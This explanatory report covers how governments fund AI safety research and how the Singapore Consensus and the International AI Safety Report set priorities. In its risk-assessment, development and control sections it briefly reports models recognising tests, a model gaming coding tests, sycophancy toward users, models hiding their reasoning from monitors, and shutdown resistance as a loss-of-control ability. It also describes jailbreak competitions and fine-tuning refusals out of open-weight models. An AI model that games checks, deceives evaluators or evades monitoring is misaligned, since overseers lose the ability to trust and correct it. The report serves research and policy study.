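# How national governments set AI safety research agendas and anchor them to international consensus

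## What are an AI safety research agenda, a safety institute and an expert consensus?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is technical work on measuring, preventing and containing harm from AI systems, as distinct from making them more capable. Companies and universities did it first. Since late 2023 a number of governments have also funded it, mostly through new public bodies, many of them called AI safety institutes. Over the same period, scientists from many countries have met to list the problems this research should address first. The best-known result is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, was revised at a second meeting there in May 2026, and is not binding on any government.

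### What counts as safety research

The systems discussed here are general-purpose AI systems, which can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. Chatbots are a familiar example, but a self-driving car's software is too narrow to qualify. The few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do.

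Governments fund research on how to stop such tests from underrating a system. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the plan for the first of the institutes, calls this problem the "evaluation-capability gap". Suppose testers ask a model to find a security flaw in a piece of software, and it fails. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may have worded the request badly, allowed too few attempts, or left out tools that a determined attacker would have supplied. In the second case, the government has a reassuring result about a dangerous system. Researchers vary the wording, the tools and the number of attempts to try to find the point at which further effort stops revealing new abilities. The problem remains unsolved. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British institute, now called the AI Security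 Institute, announced joint guidance from ten governments' institutes and offices that covers how to draw out a model's full ability.

A project's purpose often separates safety from capability research better than its technique does. Capability research might use the same model and the same software flaw, but its aim would be a model that finds more flaws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers only work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Safety work can still help capability research, however. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) points out that an institute might keep its methods for drawing out a model's abilities private, because others could use them to build stronger systems.

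Regulators set rules that developers must obey, while safety researchers produce evidence that regulators may or may not use. The UK government wrote in its 2023 plan that its AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, both takes part in international work on safety science and draws up codes of practice for developers under the EU's AI Act, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

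### Why governments pay for it

The case for publicly funding AI safety research is that firms left to themselves do too little of it. A developer that finds a better way to detect dangerous abilities pays for all of the work. Once it publishes the method, rivals can use it for free, and many of the people it protects were never the developer's customers. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot easily exclude those who did not pay. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes this pattern in AI, where spending on capabilities continues to outpace spending on safety. It uses the term "area of mutual interest" for safety work that rivals can share without losing much competitive advantage, and draws a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information.

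Firms capture some of the benefit of safety research, since customers hesitate to buy what they do not trust. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, told CSIS that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". If she is right, developers will pay for a good deal of safety research out of self-interest, and the public-good argument justifies state money only for the rest. The British plan fits that narrower argument, since the institute was to concentrate on research that academia or industry cannot or do not take forward. The UK government also gave two reasons that have little to do with public goods. First, companies were running most evaluations of the most advanced systems themselves, and no outsider could verify the results. Second, tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

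The shortfall is worse because AI risks cross borders. A developer in one country can release an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and a criminal on another continent can use it. Safety research that one government funds therefore also protects people in other countries, so each government, like each firm, has some reason to wait for another to pay. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and that cooperation is the best way to address them.

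Cooperation also saves money. CSIS expected governments that share priorities and staff knowledge to avoid paying twice for the same research. Adan and colleagues held that no country is immune to unsafe AI, but thought it might be wasteful for every country to set up its own institute. This matters most for smaller states, meaning those with no frontier developer and little public money or computing power for this research. AI systems built elsewhere still affect these states, which have little ability to test them.

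### The institutes and their network

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and does or funds safety research. CSIS listed a third function, writing guidance for companies and public bodies, and said that governments rarely give all three to one organisation.

The UK and the United States announced the first institutes just before and during the summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023, though people often date them to its aftermath. The British prime minister announced the UK institute on 26 October, a week before the summit, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the science secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023). It took over from an existing government taskforce. The United States announced its own institute at the summit. TIME reported that both governments wanted the technical capacity to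 evaluate cutting-edge models. The US government put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Japan, Singapore and the EU's AI Office followed in early 2024.

The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the American renaming as a pivot away from "safety". The work has changed less than the new names might suggest. The AI Security Institute lists testing leading systems before their public release among its tasks, and NIST's renamed industry consortium has groups for testing and for chemical and biological security.

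At the second summit, in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) on 21 May 2024. They declared a shared ambition to link their institutes in an international network and said they intended to "define priorities" in coordination. They also intended to use common assessments to guide their policies "where appropriate", and gave the International AI Safety Report as an example. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, a government-backed review of evidence on general-purpose AI risks.

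The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed there but now take part only through the EU. The United States became the first chair, hoping to avoid what NIST called "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the launch came with more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

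In the network's founding mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), the members call themselves technical organisations. Just before the launch, Adan and colleagues found no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions, and thought the network "better conceptualized as a gathering of various different entities" than as a single entity.

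Since December 2025 the network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that omits the word "safety". The UK government's press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, confirmed the change after a meeting in San Diego and named Britain as coordinator. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute listed the same ten members as at the network's founding.

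China is missing from that list, although it joined the Bletchley Declaration. Adan and colleagues attribute its absence partly to possible reluctance in the United States and allied countries. Scientists have been less divided. The steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. The scientists' meetings form a separate track from the governments' summits and from the network. The first, on 26 April 2025, drew over 100 people according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), and they came from 11 countries according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The three tracks interleave as follows.

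| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | First AI safety summit; 28 countries and the EU issue the Bletchley Declaration |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul | Second summit; ten countries and the EU endorse the statement of intent |
| 20–21 November 2024 | San Francisco | First meeting of the network of institutes |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit |
| 26 April 2025 | Singapore | Scientists' meeting that leads to the first Singapore Consensus |
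| December 2025 | San Diego | The network meets and takes its present name |
| Early 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit |
| 18–19 May 2026 | Singapore | Second scientists' meeting, with participants from 13 countries; the revised consensus appears in July |

### What it means to anchor a programme to a consensus

A research agenda lists, in order of priority, the problems that a funder or institute intends to work on or pay for. The order matters because budgets are limited, and applicants learn little from a funder that calls 20 problems urgent. An expert consensus statement records what specialists from several countries agree on, and it does not bind governments. The Singapore Consensus is a statement of this kind, and its subject is a research agenda. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, explains that the organisers of the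 2025 meeting wanted to identify research areas that scientists broadly agree are valuable, at a time of vigorous dispute over how to keep AI safe. The contributors took part as individuals and attached no budget to the list, so it becomes a spending plan only if a funder adopts it.

Anchoring means basing a national programme on an expert consensus statement. There are three tests for it: whether the programme cites the statement, whether the topics it funds match the statement, and whether the statement changed what the funder paid for.

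An invented example shows how a call for proposals can pass the first two tests and fail the third. A research council has $12 million for AI safety. In January its board allocates $6 million to safety tests of chatbots in the national language, $4 million to measuring how much AI helps cyberattackers, and $2 million to tools that detect AI-made images. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus comes out in July. Before the council publishes its call in September, an official adds an opening paragraph that cites the consensus and a table that files each project under one of its headings. The call now passes the first test. It also passes the second, because the 2026 edition recommends safety benchmarks in many languages, harder cyber evaluations and better detection tools. But it fails the third, because the projects and sums haven't changed since January and the council would have funded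 the same work without the consensus. The call would have passed if the board had, for example, moved the $2 million from image detection to the safety of open-weight models and recorded the consensus as its reason.

Citing an expert consensus is weak evidence that a programme follows it, because a citation takes only a paragraph to write. A match in topics is better evidence, though a list broad enough for 100 specialists to agree on will cover most things a sensible funder might choose anyway. What the programme leaves out and how it divides its money are more informative than the overlap in topics. A match can also arise because the programme influenced the consensus. CAISI is the renamed US institute, and after the network's San Diego meeting NIST (2026) wrote that the preliminary consensus on evaluation practice "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts". Someone who compared only the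 two texts could easily conclude that CAISI had followed the network.

The third test requires knowing what a government would have done without the consensus statement, which outsiders can seldom observe directly. The best evidence is drafts, board minutes and budgets from before and after publication, followed by testimony from the officials who made the choice. Dates can at least rule out influence. For example, the Singapore Consensus cannot have influenced money that a government committed before April 2025. A missing citation is much weaker evidence against influence, because an official may read a statement, move funds accordingly and never mention it in print.

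## How are international statements on AI safety research written, and what do they commit anyone to?

The Singapore Consensus took many of its topics from earlier research agendas, and government bodies had written two of these.

### How the Singapore Consensus is drafted

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe the process in a few paragraphs of the first edition. An Expert Planning Committee of eight researchers, all from universities and research institutes, prepared a consultation draft. The committee drew mainly on the International AI Safety Report, but also used at least 13 other agendas and frameworks. These included one each from the UK's AI Safety Institute, NIST, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The committee cites the other eight by their authors' names.

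Everyone attending the Singapore conference received the draft. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it there on 26 April 2025, and participants also commented in writing. The text was revised several times before publication. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, so the host government was involved in the drafting as well as the invitations.

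The second edition came out in July 2026, after more than 100 participants from 13 countries met on 18 and 19 May (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The committee grew from eight members to 14. All the original members stayed, and the new ones included an official of the Singapore agency and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body. The committee had prepared the draft in 2025, but in 2026 it received one for comment, as the other participants did. The new edition draws on the International AI Safety Report and "complementary recent research prioritisation frameworks", but its account of the process, unlike the first edition's, does not name the frameworks. It also has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight, for which developers described their current practices.

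### What "consensus" means here

Neither edition's account of the process mentions a vote, a scoring exercise or a procedure for recording dissent. Participants commented, and the writers decided what to change. Both editions describe the aim as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". In practice, consensus means that the writers judged the text acceptable to most of the people they consulted. Without a vote, there are no figures for the support behind each topic, so readers can't distinguish a topic that many participants considered essential from one that a few proposed and nobody opposed.

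This way of working makes it easy to add topics and hard to rank them. Song and colleagues write that they tried to include suggestions from academia, industry and civil society. For example, a participant who wants more research on watermarks for AI-made images can ask for a sentence about it, and the other participants lose nothing by agreeing. But if she asks the writers to rank watermarks above tests for cyberattack skills, everyone who works on those tests has a reason to object.

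The 2026 edition includes a note for policymakers that sorts the research into seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse and child safety, without ranking them. The executive summary calls some problems critical in light of the past year's developments but doesn't rank those either, so a funder has no order of priority to follow. In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities, but add that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research objectives. The conclusion doesn't identify who disagreed or about which topics.

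According to the website of the Singapore Conference on AI, the 2025 document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on important research areas. The organisers therefore hoped for agreement from the start, which is different from trying to find out whether it existed. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, of Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. Because they all had a chance to object to each topic, their agreement is decent evidence that every topic is worth some funding, but poor evidence that any particular one should get more.

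Contributors to the Consensus did not bind their employers. Song and colleagues state that contributors gave their views "in their individual capacities", and that these do not necessarily reflect the views of their organisations. The contributors include a researcher from a British institute and one from OpenAI, but their participation does not make the Consensus British policy or commit OpenAI to fund any of the research it describes.

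### Who backs the International AI Safety Report

Governments have a more formal role in the International AI Safety Report. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for it. The UK government commissioned it, according to the project's PR Newswire release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The British institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025.

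The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the second full edition, describes how it is written. A team of over 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gives "technical feedback only", and the writers take up comments "where appropriate". A government can therefore object to a chapter through its nominee, but the writers can still publish it unchanged.

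For most countries, "backing" the Report means having nominated one reviewer, who does not necessarily work for the government. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, lists officials from the US Department of Commerce and Kenya's technology ministry on its panel, but also a University of New South Wales professor nominated by Australia and a Sony executive nominated by Japan. Both editions state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

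This helps to explain why the 2025 Consensus says that 33 governments backed the Report and the 2026 Consensus says that 29 national governments did, even though only one government left.

The panel for the first full edition had nominees from 30 countries and three organisations: the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). That makes 33, so Song and colleagues had counted the organisations as governments. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) more accurately gives the total as "33 countries and intergovernmental organizations". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in a summary on Bengio's website, report that the panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from 29 nations and the same three organisations, which makes 32 by the earlier count.

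The United States is the only country on the 2025 panel that is missing from the 2026 one, and no country joined. The change came late, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries in a November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The commentary blog equitablefutures reported in *Disappointed But Not Surprised* that Bengio had confirmed the US government declined to back the new edition. It was unclear whether the government objected to the contents or was pulling back from such international work more generally.

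The practical loss was small, because the Report lost only one reviewer, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 draft. The symbolic loss was larger, because most of the leading developers are American. Despite the decision, the United States was still in the network of safety institutes in July 2026.

The Report makes no specific policy recommendations. The Singapore Consensus calls itself an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report, meaning that it turns the Report's account of the evidence into a list of research to do. The Report also claims less agreement than the Consensus does. Its contributors wrote in 2025 that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Before the 2026 summit in India, Bengio told the newsletter Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that he expected no treaties there, though he thought such events help informal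 coordination.

The Report and the Consensus also have many contributors in common. Bengio chairs the Report and has sat on the committee for both editions of the Consensus. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the 2025 Report and then a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus. Stephen Casper, another lead writer of that edition, has been in the writing group for both full editions of the Report. When a government finds the same problem in both documents, the agreement therefore partly reflects the opinions of the same people.

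### Statements that scientists sign

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of senior scientists from China and the West, run by the Safe AI Forum. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Each produced a statement, which scientists signed by name. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the computer scientist Andrew Yao as a signatory at Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, at Beijing and Venice.

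Signing a statement is a stronger endorsement than being listed as a contributor, because signatories put their names to the whole text. The Singapore contributors took part in a discussion and commented on a draft, and some may well have disliked parts of the final text.

The Dialogues' texts are also more political. In Beijing the scientists recommended red lines for AI development, and in Venice they called AI safety a "global public good" and urged governments to cooperate. The Singapore Consensus excludes policy research, and The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* noted that the 2025 edition deliberately left out political questions. The Singapore text is therefore more useful to a science ministry looking for projects to fund, while the Dialogues are more useful to a foreign ministry that wants scientific support for negotiating limits on AI.

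Such statements can matter without legal force. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the Dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The article is not a neutral source, because Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, was a partner in the Venice meeting. Even in this account, governments created the obligations by negotiating and ratifying treaties, and the scientists' part was to persuade them.

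### What each document obliges a government to do

The Singapore Consensus does not require any government to fund a project, change a budget or reply. No government signed it, and Bengio and colleagues state in the 2026 edition that it is "not a policy document".

That edition nevertheless comes closer to policy than the phrase suggests. Its writers hope it can "inform research funding", and the note for policymakers is meant to put the research areas in terms that funders and standards bodies can use. In the conclusion, they argue that technical solutions need "robust policies" beside them and ask policymakers to arrange for more transparency and reporting from frontier developers. These are requests, which governments can ignore without breaking any promise.

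Political leaders sometimes sign statements on AI safety themselves. On 22 September 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, endorsed a joint statement initiated by the Norwegian prime minister and the Finnish president. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reported that 21 other leaders had signed, including those of Canada and Australia. The leaders called for mandatory testing of frontier systems before release, shared reporting of serious incidents and access to scientific expertise for countries in all regions. They also urged UN member states to explore a new international institution for frontier AI. The statement is an appeal, not a treaty, but opposition politicians in Australia can now ask why their government has not acted on a text that its prime minister signed, which they cannot do with the Singapore Consensus.

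| Document | Who puts their name to it | What governments do | What it obliges a government to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Contributors, as individuals in 2025 | Singapore hosts and helps to write; staff of several national institutes contribute | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and the writing team | The UK commissioned it; 29 countries nominated a reviewer for the 2026 edition | Nothing |
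| IDAIS statements | The scientists who sign | Governments receive the appeal | Nothing |
| Leaders' statement of September 2026 | Heads of state and government | Leaders sign | Nothing in law; critics can hold signatories to their words |

### How national agendas feed into the Consensus

No government has to follow the Consensus, so it can influence national programmes only by persuasion. National work has also influenced the Consensus. The committee included the British and American agendas among its sources in 2025, before any programme could have cited the result. In the second edition's discussion of common protocols for AI agents, Bengio and colleagues cite a standards initiative that CAISI, the American institute, began in 2026. For each principle in the companion report, they also describe existing governance in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU.

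Staff also carry national priorities into the text. The 2025 contributors included three people from the British institute, others from the Japanese, South Korean and French institutes, and one from the EU's AI Office. The 2026 list adds an official from India's technology ministry and researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body. They took part as researchers, but they probably brought their institutions' priorities with them. The American institute had nobody on the 2025 list, so its views reached that edition through its parent agency's published work.

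This complicates the test of whether a programme's topics match the Consensus. Suppose the British institute names a problem in its 2024 agenda, the Singapore committee copies it into the 2025 Consensus, and the institute funds work on it in 2026. The topics match, and the 2026 call for proposals may even cite the Consensus, but the idea came from the institute. The citation might still have helped officials defend the spending to their finance ministry, a real effect but a much smaller one than changing their minds. A match is stronger evidence of influence for a country whose agenda was not among the sources and whose officials did not comment on the draft. For Britain and the United States, better evidence would be a topic that was missing from their earlier agendas and appeared in their programmes only after the Consensus.

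## Which research do the statements put first?

The executive summary of the 2026 Singapore Consensus lists three problems as critical: the growing misuse of AI, above all for cyberattacks and sexual images; the safety of open-weight models; and the ability of some models to recognise a test or get around human checks in other ways.

Bengio and colleagues sort the research on these and many other problems into four areas: risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. This follows the engineering principle of defence in depth, in which each layer is meant to catch what the others miss. For example, a chatbot might help someone break into a company's network. Before release, testers try to find out how much help it can give, which is risk assessment. Its developer trains it to refuse, which is part of development. After release, a filter checks for requests that get past the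 training, which is control. The company whose network is at risk also learns to patch its software quickly in case an attack still gets through, which is societal resilience.

### Risk assessment

Risk assessment means estimating how severe a harm could be and how likely it is. Developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, a level of danger that calls for a specific response such as extra safeguards. The most common tool is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a score. Governments can learn more about misuse from an uplift study, though it is slower. Researchers give the same task to two groups of people, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. The difference measures how much the model adds to what people could already do.

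The newest open problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results could not reliably show whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Testers can remove giveaways, for example by replacing an obviously invented company with a realistic one. But a model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognised it, so testers can't easily tell whether they have succeeded.

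Estimating the worst case is an older problem. A system may fail in worse ways than any its testers provoke. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests missed how readily GPT-4o flattered its users, and the model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. In the same year Zou and colleagues ran a public competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Researchers can get closer to the true worst case by testing versions of a model that don't refuse requests, or by making small changes to its internal parameters, but no established method gives high confidence in the estimate.

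Outside evaluators also need secure access to models. Ideally, they could test a model without being able to copy its parameters, and the developer would not learn which tests they ran. Bengio and colleagues consider this technically possible. Deeper access allows better tests but creates more ways for a valuable model to leak, and nobody has settled how much access each kind of test needs. Much of the remaining work is engineering, which a government institute may find easier to fund than a university.

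Some useful risk assessment needs no access. Dai and colleagues analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found sharp rises in talk of emotional dependence nearly six months before journalists reported it. Loss of control, where AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it, is harder to study because it hasn't happened. Researchers measure the abilities an AI system would need for it, such as copying itself to other computers or resisting shutdown. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that evidence for such abilities was growing, but that the abilities were still insufficient for a loss of control.

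### Developing trustworthy systems

The research on development has three parts: specification (deciding what a system should do), design (building it), and verification (checking that it meets the specification).

Specification is difficult because training rewards what developers can measure, which may differ from what they want. A chatbot trained on users' approval may pander to their opinions. One AI system found flaws in how its programming work was scored and used them to pass the tests without solving the problems. Developers also have trouble saying what a model should refuse, because a user can split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. And people disagree about how AI should behave. Bengio and colleagues call that disagreement "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", though they think procedures similar to voting could produce answers that most people accept.

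One of the main open problems in design is robustness to deliberate attack. Training models on known attacks has greatly increased the effort attackers need, but human experts and attack programs still consistently succeed. Developers have to prepare for every kind of attack, including those nobody has invented yet, because an attacker needs only one that works. The same model is also often more likely to comply with a harmful request when it runs as an AI agent than when it runs as a chatbot, so developers can't assume that a model that is safe as a chatbot will be safe as an agent.

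Verification falls furthest short of what other industries expect. Engineers can estimate how likely a jet engine is to fail, but nobody can do this for a frontier model. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, might show that the software confining a model has a particular safety property, though such methods aren't yet practical for frontier systems. Researchers also study models' internal workings, which is called mechanistic interpretability, and some developers now use it to supplement their safety tests. Bengio and colleagues write that it is unclear how much practical value it adds to simpler methods. A funder could reasonably require grantees to make that comparison.

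### Control

Control covers monitoring a running system and intervening when something goes wrong. Monitors can examine what users type, what the system produces, or the reasoning many models write out before they answer. Intervening may mean blocking an answer or stopping an agent before it acts.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning work only if that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that picks B on a multiple-choice test because the correct answer is always B, then presents a logical argument for the choice. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, the model may hide the reasoning but keep the behaviour, which would make the monitor unreliable.

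The other main problem is that people can't read everything that large numbers of AI systems produce, so developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, including in safety evaluations. The supervising AI then needs to be checked too. Researchers are testing whether a weaker but more trusted model can monitor a stronger one, and whether a debate between two models helps a human judge find the truth. These methods may not work for systems far more capable than people. They could also help developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor, and Bengio and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", which is using safety to justify research that brings no net gain in safety.

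### Societal resilience

Resilience research starts from the assumption that prevention will sometimes fail. It covers tracking how AI spreads and who uses it, responding to incidents, and building the infrastructure that AI agents need to interact with people and each other. Some of the work is well outside computer science. For example, the priorities for biological security include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker who had already got help from an AI model.

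One open problem is that outsiders see little of how developers use their most capable models before releasing them. Developers now use these models throughout their own organisations, including to develop new models. Bengio and colleagues write that even basic measures are missing, such as how research effort is divided between people and AI, or whether automated safety work is keeping pace with automated capabilities work. Money alone won't solve the problem, because researchers depend on the companies for these figures.

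The largest barrier to identifying AI-made content is getting companies to adopt common standards. Developers can put a watermark, a hidden signal, into an image, but others can remove it by altering the image, so better watermarks would also help. The note for policymakers makes the same point about adoption in child safety, where it calls the science "comparatively mature". Methods that already existed could also have prevented several prominent incidents of the past year. In these cases, a government might do more good by requiring companies to use existing methods than by paying for research.

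Agents raise a similar adoption problem. Researchers have made progress on credentials that show which agent is acting and for whom, but some popular agents still ignore the files websites use to set rules for automated visitors. Tools to detect agents' harmful behaviour and undo its effects are less mature, and most work only inside a single company's system.

### What changed after 2025

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) had three research areas and covered resilience in one paragraph at the end of the chapter on control. Singapore officials called that edition a "living document" in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, and the 2026 revision was substantial.

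Resilience became a fourth area mainly because misuse had grown. Bengio and colleagues concluded that prevention alone was not enough. Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used its model in a largely automated series of cyberattacks. Research by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, found that 1.2 million children across 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. New models have also raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, which helps defenders only if they can patch the flaws before attackers exploit them.

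The new area is partly a rearrangement, however. The 2025 edition already included research on watermarks, tracing models and identifying agents, but in the control category. Counting topics could therefore overstate a country's move towards resilience, because a programme on watermarks would have changed category in July 2026 without changing its work. The new topics include developers' internal use of AI and institutions for a world with many agents.

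Open-weight models also gained space, going from a shared part of a section on robustness in 2025 to a section of their own in 2026. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks. Some closed models already have enough cyber and biological ability that their developers added safeguards against misuse, so open-weight models with similar abilities may follow within a year. Those safeguards won't be much use on a model that anyone can modify.

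The 2025 edition mentioned models that behave differently in simulations only briefly, in a passage on the theory of AI agents. The 2026 edition treats this behavior as a practical obstacle to testing and covers it in the chapter on risk assessment. Agents now have two sections under the heading of development and one under resilience, and they are also the subject of the companion report.

Other topics became less prominent. Song and colleagues had separate sections on the science of measurement and on precise edits to a trained model, and they discussed how to stop a rival from copying a model by training another to imitate it. None of these topics has its own section in the 2026 edition, which doesn't explain why. The discussion of off-switches has moved to the companion report.

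### Ten principles for AI agents

The companion report on agents sets out ten principles.

| Principle | What it means |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access that its current task needs |
| Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, and on whose behalf |
| Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what the agent did |
| Validated deployment | Testing before release becomes stricter as the agent's autonomy grows |
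| Adversarial resilience | The agent can withstand attacks, including instructions hidden in the material it reads |
| Multi-agent stability | One agent's error doesn't spread through a whole group |
| Runtime assurance | Independent monitors check that the agent still behaves as it did in testing |
| Interruptibility | People can pause, stop or reverse its actions, and the agent can't interfere |
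| Legibility | People can understand why the agent acted as it did |
| Human oversight | People make the decisions at points where the risk is high |

Least privilege has the clearest support. It comes from ordinary computer security, and agencies in Singapore, the United States and China all recommend it for AI agents. Multi-agent stability is among the newest principles and has fewer tested tools. Human oversight is widely accepted but already becoming less reliable, because people who see many requests for approval start to approve them without reading them.

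When several developers or governments independently adopt a principle, Bengio and colleagues treat this as a sign of convergence. Convergence makes common standards easier to write, but it is weak evidence that a measure works, since firms can share a mistaken belief. Much of the material also comes from developers' descriptions of their own products. The companion report calls its findings exploratory and says that post-deployment research on how people use agents is a key priority. Such research could show, for instance, whether approval requests stop harmful actions or only annoy people.

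### From a priority to a project

Safeguards for open-weight models are a good example of how a priority can become a project that a government could fund. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons and then releases it. Someone downloads the model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on a small set of new examples) until it no longer refuses. Filters around the original model don't help, because the user can leave them out, and the developer can't recall the copies.

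Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, but two other methods target that knowledge. Data filtering removes dangerous text before pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, so the model never learns it. Unlearning suppresses the knowledge afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and colleagues, who found that a model trained on filtered data was over ten times more resistant to acquiring the knowledge through fine-tuning than models protected by later training. Unlearning has done less well. Casper and colleagues found that the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small update to the model. The 2025 edition had put the figure for tamper-resistance methods at "dozens". That suggests progress, though the figures come from different studies and may not be comparable.

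A hypothetical project could test both filtering and unlearning. A research team trains three copies of a small model: one on ordinary data, one on filtered data, and one on ordinary data followed by unlearning. A separate team then attacks the two protected copies by fine-tuning them on biology texts like those the filter removed. After 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, this team gives each copy one multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and another of ordinary biology.

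Suppose the unprotected copy scores 65% on the hazardous test and guessing would score 25%, a gap of 40 points. Before the project starts, the teams agree that a safeguard succeeds if a protected copy regains less than half of that gap after 10,000 steps, so it must score below 45%. It also may lose no more than two points on ordinary biology, because a medical school would have little use for a model that can't explain how vaccines work. If the filtered copy scores 30% after 1,000 steps and 60% after 10,000, it fails, although the safeguard has still made the attack require more training steps.

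Passing would not prove the model safe. The attackers might have missed a better method, and a result from a small model might not hold for a large one. A filtered model might also be able to use a dangerous document that the user supplies. A multiple-choice score does not show whether the model would help a person in a laboratory, which would take an uplift study to measure. A pass would still give open-weight developers a method worth trying at full scale and a way to test how well their own models resist malicious fine-tuning, which few of them do now.

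Pretraining is expensive, so a university would probably need time on a national supercomputer or a partnership with a company that already releases open-weight models. The attack costs much less, so it suits a smaller group. A safety institute could hold the hazardous test questions, since publishing them would defeat the purpose. The section on open-weight models in the 2026 Consensus relies heavily on research by Stephen Casper, one of its lead writers, so a funder would do well to have people outside his circle repeat the results.

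### Which research can rivals share?

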